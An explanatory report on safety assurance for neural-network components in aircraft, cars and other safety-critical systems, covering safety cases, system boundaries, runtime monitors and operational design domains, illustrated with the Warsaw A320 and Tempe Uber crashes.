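# Assuring AI components in safety-critical systems: boundaries, operating conditions, runtime checks, explanations and accountability

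## What a safety argument is, and why learned components make it harder

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes, an infusion pump or a nuclear reactor's protection system. Before such a system enters service, its makers usually have to persuade a regulator that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. The methods for doing this were developed for parts that engineers specify line by line. Many newer systems also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from written rules.

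Aviation shows how much safety the older methods can achieve. Large passenger aircraft have a target of no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) puts the actual rate of fatal accidents within a factor of ten to a hundred of that target, across some forty million flights a year. It attributes this record to a long habit of specifying and understanding every step of a component, which lets engineers trace what the component does back to a decision and check it. A neural network's individual steps are set by training, so engineers have no such decision to trace them back to.

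### From fault to accident

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, could not stop in time and hit an earth embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly use the accident in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* to show that software can work exactly as specified and still contribute to deaths. Spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) and reverse thrust are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software blocked them until the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified terms, the software treated the aircraft as on the ground if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, but reverse thrust required the weight condition. The crew had banked the aircraft to counter an expected crosswind, which turned out to be a tailwind, so the weight came down on one side only.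 The wheel that touched the runway slid over the water without spinning up. Neither condition was met, so the software kept the spoilers and reverse thrust blocked, and the pilots could not override it.

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm if the environment is unfavourable. In *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Kelly identifies the hazard at Warsaw as an airframe travelling down the runway at about 170 knots without braking. The tailwind, the standing water and the embankment belong to the environment, and on a longer, dry runway the same hazard might have hurt nobody. He estimates that the aircraft touched down 750 metres along the 2,800-metre runway and began braking twelve seconds later, at 1,700 metres.

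The standard terms for what goes on inside a system come from a 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the actual or supposed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant, and many errors never cause a failure. A service can also fail while complying with its specification if the specification describes the function badly, as happened at Warsaw. The fault there was in the written conditions for being on the ground, the error was a stored state of "airborne" in an aircraft that had landed, and the failure was the missing braking. Every component is itself a system, so its failure acts as a fault in the larger system.

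A *safety requirement* states what a system, or one part of it, must do or must never do to prevent a hazard or keep it from causing harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of work. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious they are, devise mitigations and turn those into requirements. They design the system only after that, then verify it against the requirements and monitor it in use.

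### A network that looks for the runway

Pilots landing an airliner today rely on each other, air traffic control and navigation aids such as GPS and the radio beams of the Instrument Landing System. Vision-based landing would supplement or perhaps replace those aids with a camera and a neural network. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in three stages. First, a network draws a box around the runway in the camera image. The system then crops the image to that box and finds key points in it, typically the runway's four corners. Finally, a pose estimator, which can use ordinary geometry rather than machine learning, calculates the aircraft's position from those points. The paper covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold. Valentin and colleagues instead train a network to find the corners directly from the image. Here, "runway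 detector" means the learned part of any of these designs.

Small errors in locating the runway in an image can cause large errors in the aircraft's estimated position. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and Valentin and colleagues note that errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. The runway's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance. In an image 1,024 pixels across with a 60-degree field of view, the format Bougacha and colleagues use, a runway 45 metres wide seen from 6,000 metres spans about seven pixels. If width were the only cue to distance, misjudging it by one pixel would shift the estimated position by roughly 900 metres.

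Such a component can fail by giving no answer or by giving a wrong one. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine both failures in a hypothetical network, related to the runway detector, that helps keep the aircraft's nose on the centreline after touchdown. Their report, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes the loss of steering data from "hazardously misleading" data. It rates both as catastrophic, which puts the system at level A, the most demanding of aviation's development levels. The two failures differ somewhat more during the approach, because a crew that loses the position estimate early enough can climb away and try again, whereas a plausible wrong position looks just like a right one. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal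 mAP* (2025) stresses that detection errors propagate to later stages and could compromise the whole of the landing guidance.

### Claims, evidence and context

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. It has a claim (what the makers want others to accept), evidence (test results, analyses, design documents) and an argument that connects the two. It also needs context, the definitions and conditions that fix what the claim means. For example, "the detector finds the runway" may be true at noon but false at midnight. Paul and colleagues hold that reasoning cannot be justified without a well-defined context. The same structure can support claims about security or reliability, and the general term for it is an *assurance case*. NCC Group (2026) quotes an international standard that defines assurance as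 "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim.

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers often draw the argument's structure as a diagram. They most commonly use goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s and which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines. In a small fragment for the runway detector, a rectangle at the top might hold the goal (GSN's word for a claim) that errors of the detector do not lead to an unsafe descent. A rounded box beside it holds the context, such as approaches in clear daylight to runways with standard markings. A parallelogram below the goal holds the strategy, which is to treat a missing position and a wrong position separately. Two narrower goals, one for each error, sit below the strategy. Further down, circles point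 to the evidence, such as a test report.

An oval with the letter A marks an assumption, a proposition that the argument uses but does not support. For example, the argument might assume that the aircraft prepares camera images in flight exactly as the developers prepared images for training. Adelard, which makes software for editing such diagrams, notes that stating an assumption explicitly can show where another party has to settle the matter.

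Drawing a safety argument as a diagram does not make it sound. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review into the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, complained that GSN charts ran to yards long and had become an end in themselves. He also warned that starting from the top goal "this aircraft is acceptably safe" can lead people to collect support for a conclusion they have already assumed.

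### The 4+1 principles, and what learning does to them

Software standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial equipment differ in wording and detail. Hawkins and colleagues argue that they all share four principles, plus one that cuts across the four, hence "4+1". Their later paper, *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (2013), uses these principles as the basis for software safety arguments. Hawkins and colleagues had conventional software in mind, and each principle is harder to satisfy when a component learns its behaviour from data.

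Under Principle 1, safety requirements must address how the software can contribute to the system's hazards, and they must name concrete failures. Some infusion pumps, for example, have read one keystroke as several, so that 10 millilitres an hour became 100. A general requirement for correct software would not have led anyone to check the keypad. For a runway detector, the broad requirement is easy to write but hard to make specific, because nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a runway. The National Academies make the same point about a car. They also say that learned perception will never be perfect, so the requirement cannot be to find the runway every time. It has to limit how large errors can be and how often they can occur. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, accept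 a detection as correct only when the overlap between the predicted box and the true one is at least 70 per cent of the area the two cover together. This is strict by the standards of computer vision, but whether it is strict enough to keep an aircraft out of danger depends on how later stages use the box.

When engineers break a requirement down into finer ones, they have to preserve its intent. This is Principle 2, and Warsaw is the standard example of breaking it. "No spoilers in the air" was a valid requirement, but "12 tons on each gear or 72 knots" did not mean the same thing in that wind and water. With ordinary software, a reviewer can read the finer requirements and object. Paul and colleagues start with a similar hierarchy, in which the system must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline and, one level down, the network must do so whenever it receives an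 image that has passed a filter. At the lowest level, they stop describing the calculation and instead require the training data to exercise all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. The last refinement, from data to behaviour, then happens in training, where the intent can be lost without anyone having written a wrong line. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Data is also always incomplete as a specification, since no one can collect an example of every possible input.

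Principle 3 requires that the software satisfy its requirements and that somebody verify that it does. Hawkins and colleagues point to the Mars Polar Lander of 1999, which probably crashed because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. They advise combining several kinds of verification, because each has gaps. Some of these kinds are of little use for a learned component. Mathematical proofs about neural networks cover only narrow properties, such as resistance to small changes in pixel values, and do not scale to large networks. Reading the code reveals little about what the network has learned. Verification therefore depends mostly on testing, which cannot by itself show that errors are absent.

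Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions, which is why, under Principle 4, makers should identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour in its own right. In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its crew false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. But a restart erased the record of the failure, so when the back-up failed too, the software went back to the broken unit. A careful engineer could in principle have found that path by studying the design. A neural network may have no such path to trace, because engineers cannot in general pick out a part of the network and say which requirement it serves. Dario and colleagues add that an image from outside the intended conditions can typically be recognised as such, while an image that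 triggers a flaw left over from training may look normal.

Paul and colleagues respond by widening the definition of a failure condition to include a wrong output for an ordinary image the network had never seen, even though the network may be performing as well as anyone could expect. Because requirements on the network cannot rule out such outputs, they require the downstream flight management system to announce a failure when three separate perception units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They concede that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions complete.

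Under the "+1" principle, confidence in software should match the software's contribution to the risk. Loss of the Boeing 777's primary flight computers could mean loss of control with no backup, so those computers needed evidence of the highest grade, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection system. Their failures are sufficiently independent that the computerised system needed less demanding evidence. Learned components make the principle harder to satisfy. The most critical uses require the kinds of evidence that are hardest to produce for a neural network, and a backup reduces that requirement only if its failures are sufficiently independent. Three copies of one network behind three cameras protect against a broken camera, but they share any mistakes the network learned in training.

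### The argument in six premises

Several groups have published argument structures for systems of this kind. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole system, not only the model. Paul and colleagues build on three "Overarching Properties": the defined behaviour is the desired one, the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable impact. The six premises below are a reconstruction from work like this and from the 4+1 principles, not the text of any standard. All six must hold for a system with a learned component to be acceptably safe in a stated use.

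1. The system boundary, the line between what counts as the system and what counts as its environment, takes in everything that can cause or prevent the hazards. For the runway detector that includes the camera, the pose estimator, the autopilot and any pilot who is expected to step in.
2. The system operates only in stated conditions, or leaves them safely. The conditions might be daylight and clear weather, and a safe exit might be an early climb away from the runway.
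3. In those conditions the learned component meets its requirement, for example a limit on how often the error in a runway corner exceeds a certain number of pixels.
4. When the component does not meet its requirement, something stops the error from causing harm.
5. There is reason to expect the same on inputs that nobody has tested, such as an airport that appears in no data set.
6. All of this stays true in service, as cameras age, airports repaint their runways and developers retrain the network.

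Premises 2, 3 and 4 fit together almost as arithmetic. Take the harm that can come about through the runway detector, and count every error that slips through as harmful, which is pessimistic. Then:

chance of harm ≤ chance of being outside the conditions with no safe exit + (chance that the component errs inside the conditions × chance that nothing stops the error)

A weak component can therefore be tolerable behind strong protection, up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours. To reach one in a billion hours, the protection may miss at most one such error in a million, which leaves no allowance for flights outside the stated conditions. Putting numbers into the formula is justified only if the other premises hold. Premise 1 is that the formula includes every route to harm, premise 5 is that the figures from tested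 images also apply to untested ones, and premise 6 is that the figures still apply in the years after approval.

Each premise also needs an owner, a person or organisation that is accountable for it. For example, Paul and colleagues' argument covers only the software component that contains the network. They assume that somebody else has verified the image preparation upstream and the disagreement check in the flight management system downstream. They also leave the operating conditions for a hierarchy of people, from the customer to the regulator, to agree on.

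## Where the boundary of the system is drawn

Most teams, like Paul and colleagues, draw the boundary of their safety argument around the part they build. Premise 1 holds only if all the safety arguments together cover everything that can cause or prevent the hazards. Makers of a system with a learned component can draw the boundary in roughly four places, and each excludes different hazards.

### Four boundaries

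The narrowest boundary encloses only the trained model. In the runway detector, the model takes an image and outputs the positions of the runway's corners. This boundary is attractive because developers can measure the model's errors on a set of test images, but it leaves out everything that happens to an image before it reaches the model. If the aircraft's software shrinks images by a slightly different method from the one used in training, the model receives pixels unlike those in its tests, and the measured error rate may no longer apply.

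A wider boundary includes the whole component, with the processing before and after the model. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a component that recognises road signs. Its first stage evens out the light, removes sensor noise and can reject images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera. This boundary still leaves out what the rest of the vehicle does with the result. In Hawkins's example, the detections go into a database of tracked objects with limited capacity, which has to merge some objects and discard others, so a sign that the model detected correctly could be lost at that stage.

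The third boundary encloses the sensors, software, controls and machine that make up the engineered system, but not the people who work with it. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where nurses should have a written prescription before they start an intravenous drug. In an emergency, a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An automated system that required an electronic prescription first could work exactly as specified and still delay the drug.

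The widest of the four boundaries adds operators and the organisation behind them, including training, staffing and supervision. Driverless cars need this boundary too. Christiansen (2026), in *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, reports that in November 2026 a Waymo car crossed police tape into a blocked intersection and support staff guided it out remotely. If a safety case relies on such help, staffing levels and the quality of the data link affect safety, just as the brakes do. Even this boundary leaves out regulators and other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, warn that AI systems may become so embedded in their social surroundings that the true boundary is wider than anyone expected.

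Widening the system's boundary to include the crew makes the system harder to evaluate, because nobody can measure a crew's attention as precisely as developers can measure an error in pixels.

### One runway detector, two answers

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a landing system may follow a wrong position without anyone stopping it on at most 1 approach in 10 million. The detector gives a sustained wrong position on 1 approach in 1,000. A runtime monitor, which watches the detector and signals when its output should not be trusted, misses 1 in 100 of these errors. The crew misses 1 in 100 of those that get past the monitor. The result just meets the target:

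1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The makers might take the crew out of the boundary because the airline wants to land in cloud so low that pilots see the runway too late to help. The same design then lets through 1 error in 100,000 approaches, which is 100 times too many, although nobody has changed the detector. To meet the target again, the makers could improve the detector to 1 error in 100,000 approaches, improve the monitor to 1 miss in 10,000 errors, or add another check that catches 99 of every 100 remaining errors.

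The crew's figure must also come from approaches where the monitor has already missed an error, because pilots may miss errors far more often on those approaches than in general. For example, haze that confuses the camera can also hide the runway from the crew. Multiplying the three figures is justified only if each allows for such shared causes.

### From a vehicle's target to a component's requirement

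Car engineers follow a standard called ISO 26262, in which they identify hazards that malfunctioning electronics could cause in the vehicle, set a safety goal for each, and break the goals down into requirements for individual hardware and software parts. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that learned software can create hazards without any component malfunctioning. It also recommended that the standard permit machine learning only inside individual components, because a single network running from sensor to steering wheel leaves engineers with few parts to analyse. A companion standard, ISO 21448, now covers functions that work as built but not well enough for the situation.

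Hawkins works through the allocation for stop signs. Safety analysis of the vehicle first sets a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs a car is likely to meet gives a tolerable chance of missing any one of them. But the model processes video frames, and the same sign appears in many of them. Engineers therefore have to decide how many frames with a detection the decision software needs, and how far from the sign the car must start to brake in bad conditions. Hawkins ends up requiring the model to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames where one is within 80 metres. The model must also report no sign in more than 99 per cent of the frames without one, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

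Whether these figures are good enough depends on the rest of the vehicle. At ten frames a second, false detections in 1 per cent of frames average one every ten seconds, which is tolerable only if the decision software waits for several frames to agree. A car at 72 kilometres an hour covers 80 metres in four seconds, or 40 frames, so a 95 per cent detection rate allows an average of two misses per sign, which would do no harm if they were scattered. But a model that detected 19 signs in every frame and missed the twentieth completely, perhaps because of a branch or graffiti, would also score about 95 per cent. The frame requirement supports the vehicle's target only if somebody also shows how the misses are distributed.

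Suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262 provides for this with the *safety element out of context*. The supplier of a braking controller, for example, writes down the requirements it expects a carmaker to have and its assumptions about the surroundings, such as how quickly another part will react when the controller signals a fault, then develops the controller to meet those requirements. The carmaker later checks each assumption against the real vehicle, and if one is false, the vehicle or the controller has to change. Many of the important assumptions about a learned component concern its inputs. If the training images came from a camera behind a flat windscreen at the height of a saloon car's mirror, installing the component in a lorry may break the assumption without anyone noticing.

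ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI elements. It defines an "AI system" as an element of a vehicle that contains one or more AI components, and the "encompassing system" as whatever that element is part of. Conventional pre-processing inside an AI system stays under ISO 26262, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, so different standards can apply to different parts of one component. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle if that AI can affect the vehicle's safety.

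Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 define the AI system's input space by describing both what may appear in the world, such as types of road and weather, and what form the data takes, such as the size and resolution of images. If the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only for part of its input space, they must tell the engineers of the encompassing system, so that those engineers can add protection or restrict the vehicle's use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists shortcomings found during operation among the sources of new requirements, so the allocation of requirements between the two systems continues after the car is on sale.

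*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken the vehicle's risk target down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that existing standards do not give engineers a way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. Hawkins's example illustrates the difficulty, because its calculation takes the tolerable number of missed signs from a separate analysis.

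### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Engineers whose design is a hundred times less dependable than required can work on the learned component or on what surrounds it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach "safe AI" and the second "safe use of AI", and argue for the second. Because engineers do not know exactly how a neural network works, Bloomfield and Rushby would treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. They also prefer to start from the system's purpose, so that engineers can identify the harms it might cause, estimate their size and work out how dependable each part must be. Engineers cannot work out that requirement from general evidence that a model is "trustworthy".

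The case for working on the component itself is strongest for perception, because whatever checks a perception component may also have to perceive things. A guard (a mechanism that can block a dangerous action) needs some information about where the runway is before it can reject a wrong estimate of its position. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such guards may themselves need AI, and ask that they be different from the component they check and demonstrably more reliable. Somebody then has to demonstrate the reliability of a learned guard, which is the task their approach was meant to avoid. Habli and colleagues add that, during operation, a monitor usually has no correct answer to compare an image classifier's output with. One response to this problem is Valentin and colleagues' attempt to find out what a landing network has learned by looking for evidence inside the model.

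Defenders of "safe use" can reply that checking is often easier than perceiving. A guard for the runway detector can use ordinary software to compare the calculated position with GPS and the aircraft's measured height, without having to find the corners of the runway to the nearest pixel. This argument works for landing at a mapped airport, but less well for a car on a dark street, where no map shows where the pedestrians are.

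A weak component can also damage the protection around it. If it raises many false alarms, its makers will be tempted to make the guards less sensitive, which then miss real emergencies. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that better models are "welcome and necessary", so the two camps differ mainly over how much of a safety argument may rest on the model. For the runway detector, the evidence favours relying on the model as little as possible, because independent measurements exist. The model's own error rate matters much more where only another learned component could notice an error.

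### Arguments that cover the whole system

Researchers at the University of York have developed templates for arguing about the safety of a whole system. One of them, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), underlies the system-level part of Habli and colleagues' BIG argument. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Below that, the system's makers argue separately about what happens inside the defined operating context and what happens when the system leaves it. They identify hazardous scenarios, then write safety requirements and operating limits to address them. These requirements and limits form the "safe operating concept", which the makers refine from the whole system down to its parts. At critical points, they must also justify their confidence. For example, because a hazardous scenario that nobody found will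 have no requirement, they explain who looked for such scenarios and how.

Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that carries a neural network for detecting wildfires. Two hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire and that they go to one that does not exist. The service must locate fires to within 200 metres, detect 95 per cent of those its instrument captures in the area of interest, and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire's start. A better network could help with the first two requirements, but the third also depends on when the satellite passes overhead and how quickly staff on the ground forward the alert, which a safety argument about the network alone would not cover.

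The BIG argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) links the system argument to others above and below it. The top level is an ethics argument, which includes the claim that benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed among everyone affected. It rules out arrangements in which some people bear only risk. The middle level has one or more system arguments, so an aircraft and the ground equipment it relies on might each have their own. Below them are arguments about the models. For a model trained for one purpose, the York group uses AMLAS, a method that follows the model from its data to its deployment. General-purpose models have a separate argument.

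The links can change what the model has to achieve. A monitor that prevents an AI flight stabiliser from sending sudden large commands to a drone's propellers reduces the stabiliser's contribution to the risk of collision, which may allow a less demanding requirement on the model. But the templates only provide places for evidence. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and they say industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The templates would at least have given some of the hazards in the following case a place in the argument.

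### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane-wide stretch of road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

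| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car continues at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
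| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, and the software tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A test of the classifier alone would have counted the changing labels as errors,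 but they became deadly because of the rules that other software applied to them.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Vasquez got no warning during that second. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. Automatic braking was limited to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the deceleration the car could achieve on that road.

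The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate how well the braking would have worked, because Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, reproduced the crash on a closed track with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

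That left Vasquez to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and avoid the crash. People watch automation less closely when it rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. In the runway example, a crew that missed one error in three instead of one in a hundred would raise the rate of unstopped errors from 1 in 10 million approaches to about 1 in 300,000.

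Some of the causes were decisions Uber had made months earlier. In autumn 2017 it had moved from two people in each car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It seldom checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, although the checks it did make found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. The group had no safety department, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager despite having no background in safety management. Uber trained operators to expect people crossing in the middle of the road, but its software could not assign a pedestrian that intention. The company knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it, without making sure that the operator was watching.

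The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, removed the braking delay and put a second person back in the car. It also resolved the conflict that had led it to switch off Volvo's braking system, by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo so that both braking systems could run together.

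Only Vasquez, the backup driver, was held criminally responsible. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported. The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County, where the county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" by Uber. Her letter, dated eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, gave no detailed reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone, and that Uber should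 share the blame for leaving her without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

### A model whose supplier does not know its use

Uber built its driving system for a known purpose, but companies can also build on a general-purpose model, which Habli and colleagues define as one created without explicit consideration of the system it will be used in. They note that developers are already working to put language models, and versions that process images, into self-driving vehicles.

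Suppose a company buys a general-purpose vision model and adapts it to find runways. The supplier may have tested how well the model describes photographs and whether it helps people do harm, but has probably never measured how accurately it locates the corners of a runway. The model therefore differs from a safety element out of context, such as a braking controller developed without knowledge of the specific vehicle. The controller's supplier develops it for a stated use, with assumptions that a carmaker can check. A general-purpose model may come without any assumptions specific enough to compare with an aircraft's camera or its range of approach angles.

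The buyer then has to write the missing requirements and supply evidence for them. In the BIG argument, the buyer would make a purpose-specific argument for the adapted model and could link it to the supplier's argument about the original. Information about the training data and known weaknesses would help, whether or not the law requires the supplier to provide it. Bloomfield and Rushby want suppliers to give developers access to the suppliers' assurance evidence and a way to attach external checks.

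A supplier may also update its model to a version that does better on general tests but misplaces the corners of a runway that the old version handled well. The supplier has no reason to look for that error, so the buyer has to keep the old version or repeat its own tests before using the new one in flight.

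## The operating conditions a safety claim assumes

Premise 2 is that the system stays within its stated conditions or leaves them safely. Engineers call those conditions the *operational design domain* (ODD), a term from the car industry. The engineering society SAE International defines it in standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". An ODD can restrict the weather, place and time of day, and can require certain kinds of road and traffic to be present or absent. For example, an ODD for motorway driving might require a central barrier and exclude pedestrians.

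The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept most of SAE's wording but narrowed its scope. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that EASA's definition covers a single "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the learned model. An aircraft approved to land in cloud can therefore carry a runway detector that works only in clear air, as long as the aircraft relies on something else in cloud. The aircraft would then be outside the detector's ODD but could still be within its own.

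### Stated conditions and real ones

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a vocabulary for describing the operational design domain (ODD) of a self-driving vehicle. It sorts conditions into scenery (fixed things such as junctions, lanes and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Boundaries should be objective, so a maker might replace "light rain" with a limit in millimetres per hour.

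The standard has two more terms for the conditions vehicles meet. The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions where the vehicle will work, and the *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around it now. A shuttle bus whose ODD excludes heavy rain might have a target domain in a city with wet autumns. The standard is inconsistent about whether the ODD or the target domain should be larger. In one passage, ISO expects the target domain to exceed the ODD in many cases, but in another it expects the ODD to contain the target domain. The first describes what often happens, though a city buying the shuttle should require something closer to the second. If the target domain is larger, the maker needs protective measures for the conditions the ODD excludes.

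An ODD also differs from a test scenario. The ODD might permit other cars on the road, while a scenario would have one of them cut in sharply. ISO also wants testers to run scenarios outside the ODD, to check that nobody can misuse the system there.

### What the network learned from, and what it gets right

Two other sets of inputs are easy to confuse with the ODD. The *training distribution* is the mix of inputs the training data was drawn from, including how common each kind was. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which a particular model gives acceptably correct outputs, so two models trained on the same data can have different scopes.

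Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the differences with a network that reads traffic signs for a car developed for Europe. They give three examples of trouble: a Chinese sign, a rare sign that appears in few training images, and a sign that the network failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. Adding the remaining combinations gives six regions:

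| Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Read correctly? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A common speed-limit sign in daylight |
| Yes | Yes | No | A sign with plenty of training images that the network still failed to learn |
| Yes | No | Yes | A rare sign that the network reads because it resembles familiar ones |
| Yes | No | No | A rare sign that the network never learned |
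| No | Yes | Either | A sign at night, if the car is meant for daylight but its training data included night images |
| No | No | Either | A Chinese sign |

Engineers can write down the first column in a specification and estimate the second from the training data. Nobody can completely fill in the third, the model scope, which Dario and colleagues call purely theoretical because mapping it would require the right answer for every possible input. Premise 2 deals with the last two rows, but it gives no protection in the second and fourth, where the car is within its stated conditions and the network is wrong.

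### Context and triggers

In a safety case, the ODD is part of the context, as clear daylight is in the runway detector's diagram. Context is not backed by evidence, so stating the ODD does not show that aircraft will use the detector only in clear daylight. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety guarantees lapse outside the ODD. The makers therefore need a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the system will stay inside the ODD or leave it safely.

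Hazards also arise inside the ODD. For cars, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) attributes these hazards to *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or limits in the performance of what engineers built. An insufficiency can stay hidden until a *triggering condition*, a feature of the driving situation, causes a reaction that may be dangerous. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of a car whose emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. In the Warsaw accident, the triggering conditions were the tailwind and the standing water.

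A runway detector could have a weakness of this kind. Cappi and colleagues note that people, consciously or not, use the black tyre marks on a runway to recognise it. A network that depended on those marks might fail on a freshly resurfaced runway, even if the landing were entirely inside the ODD, with clear daylight, a normal approach and standard runway markings.

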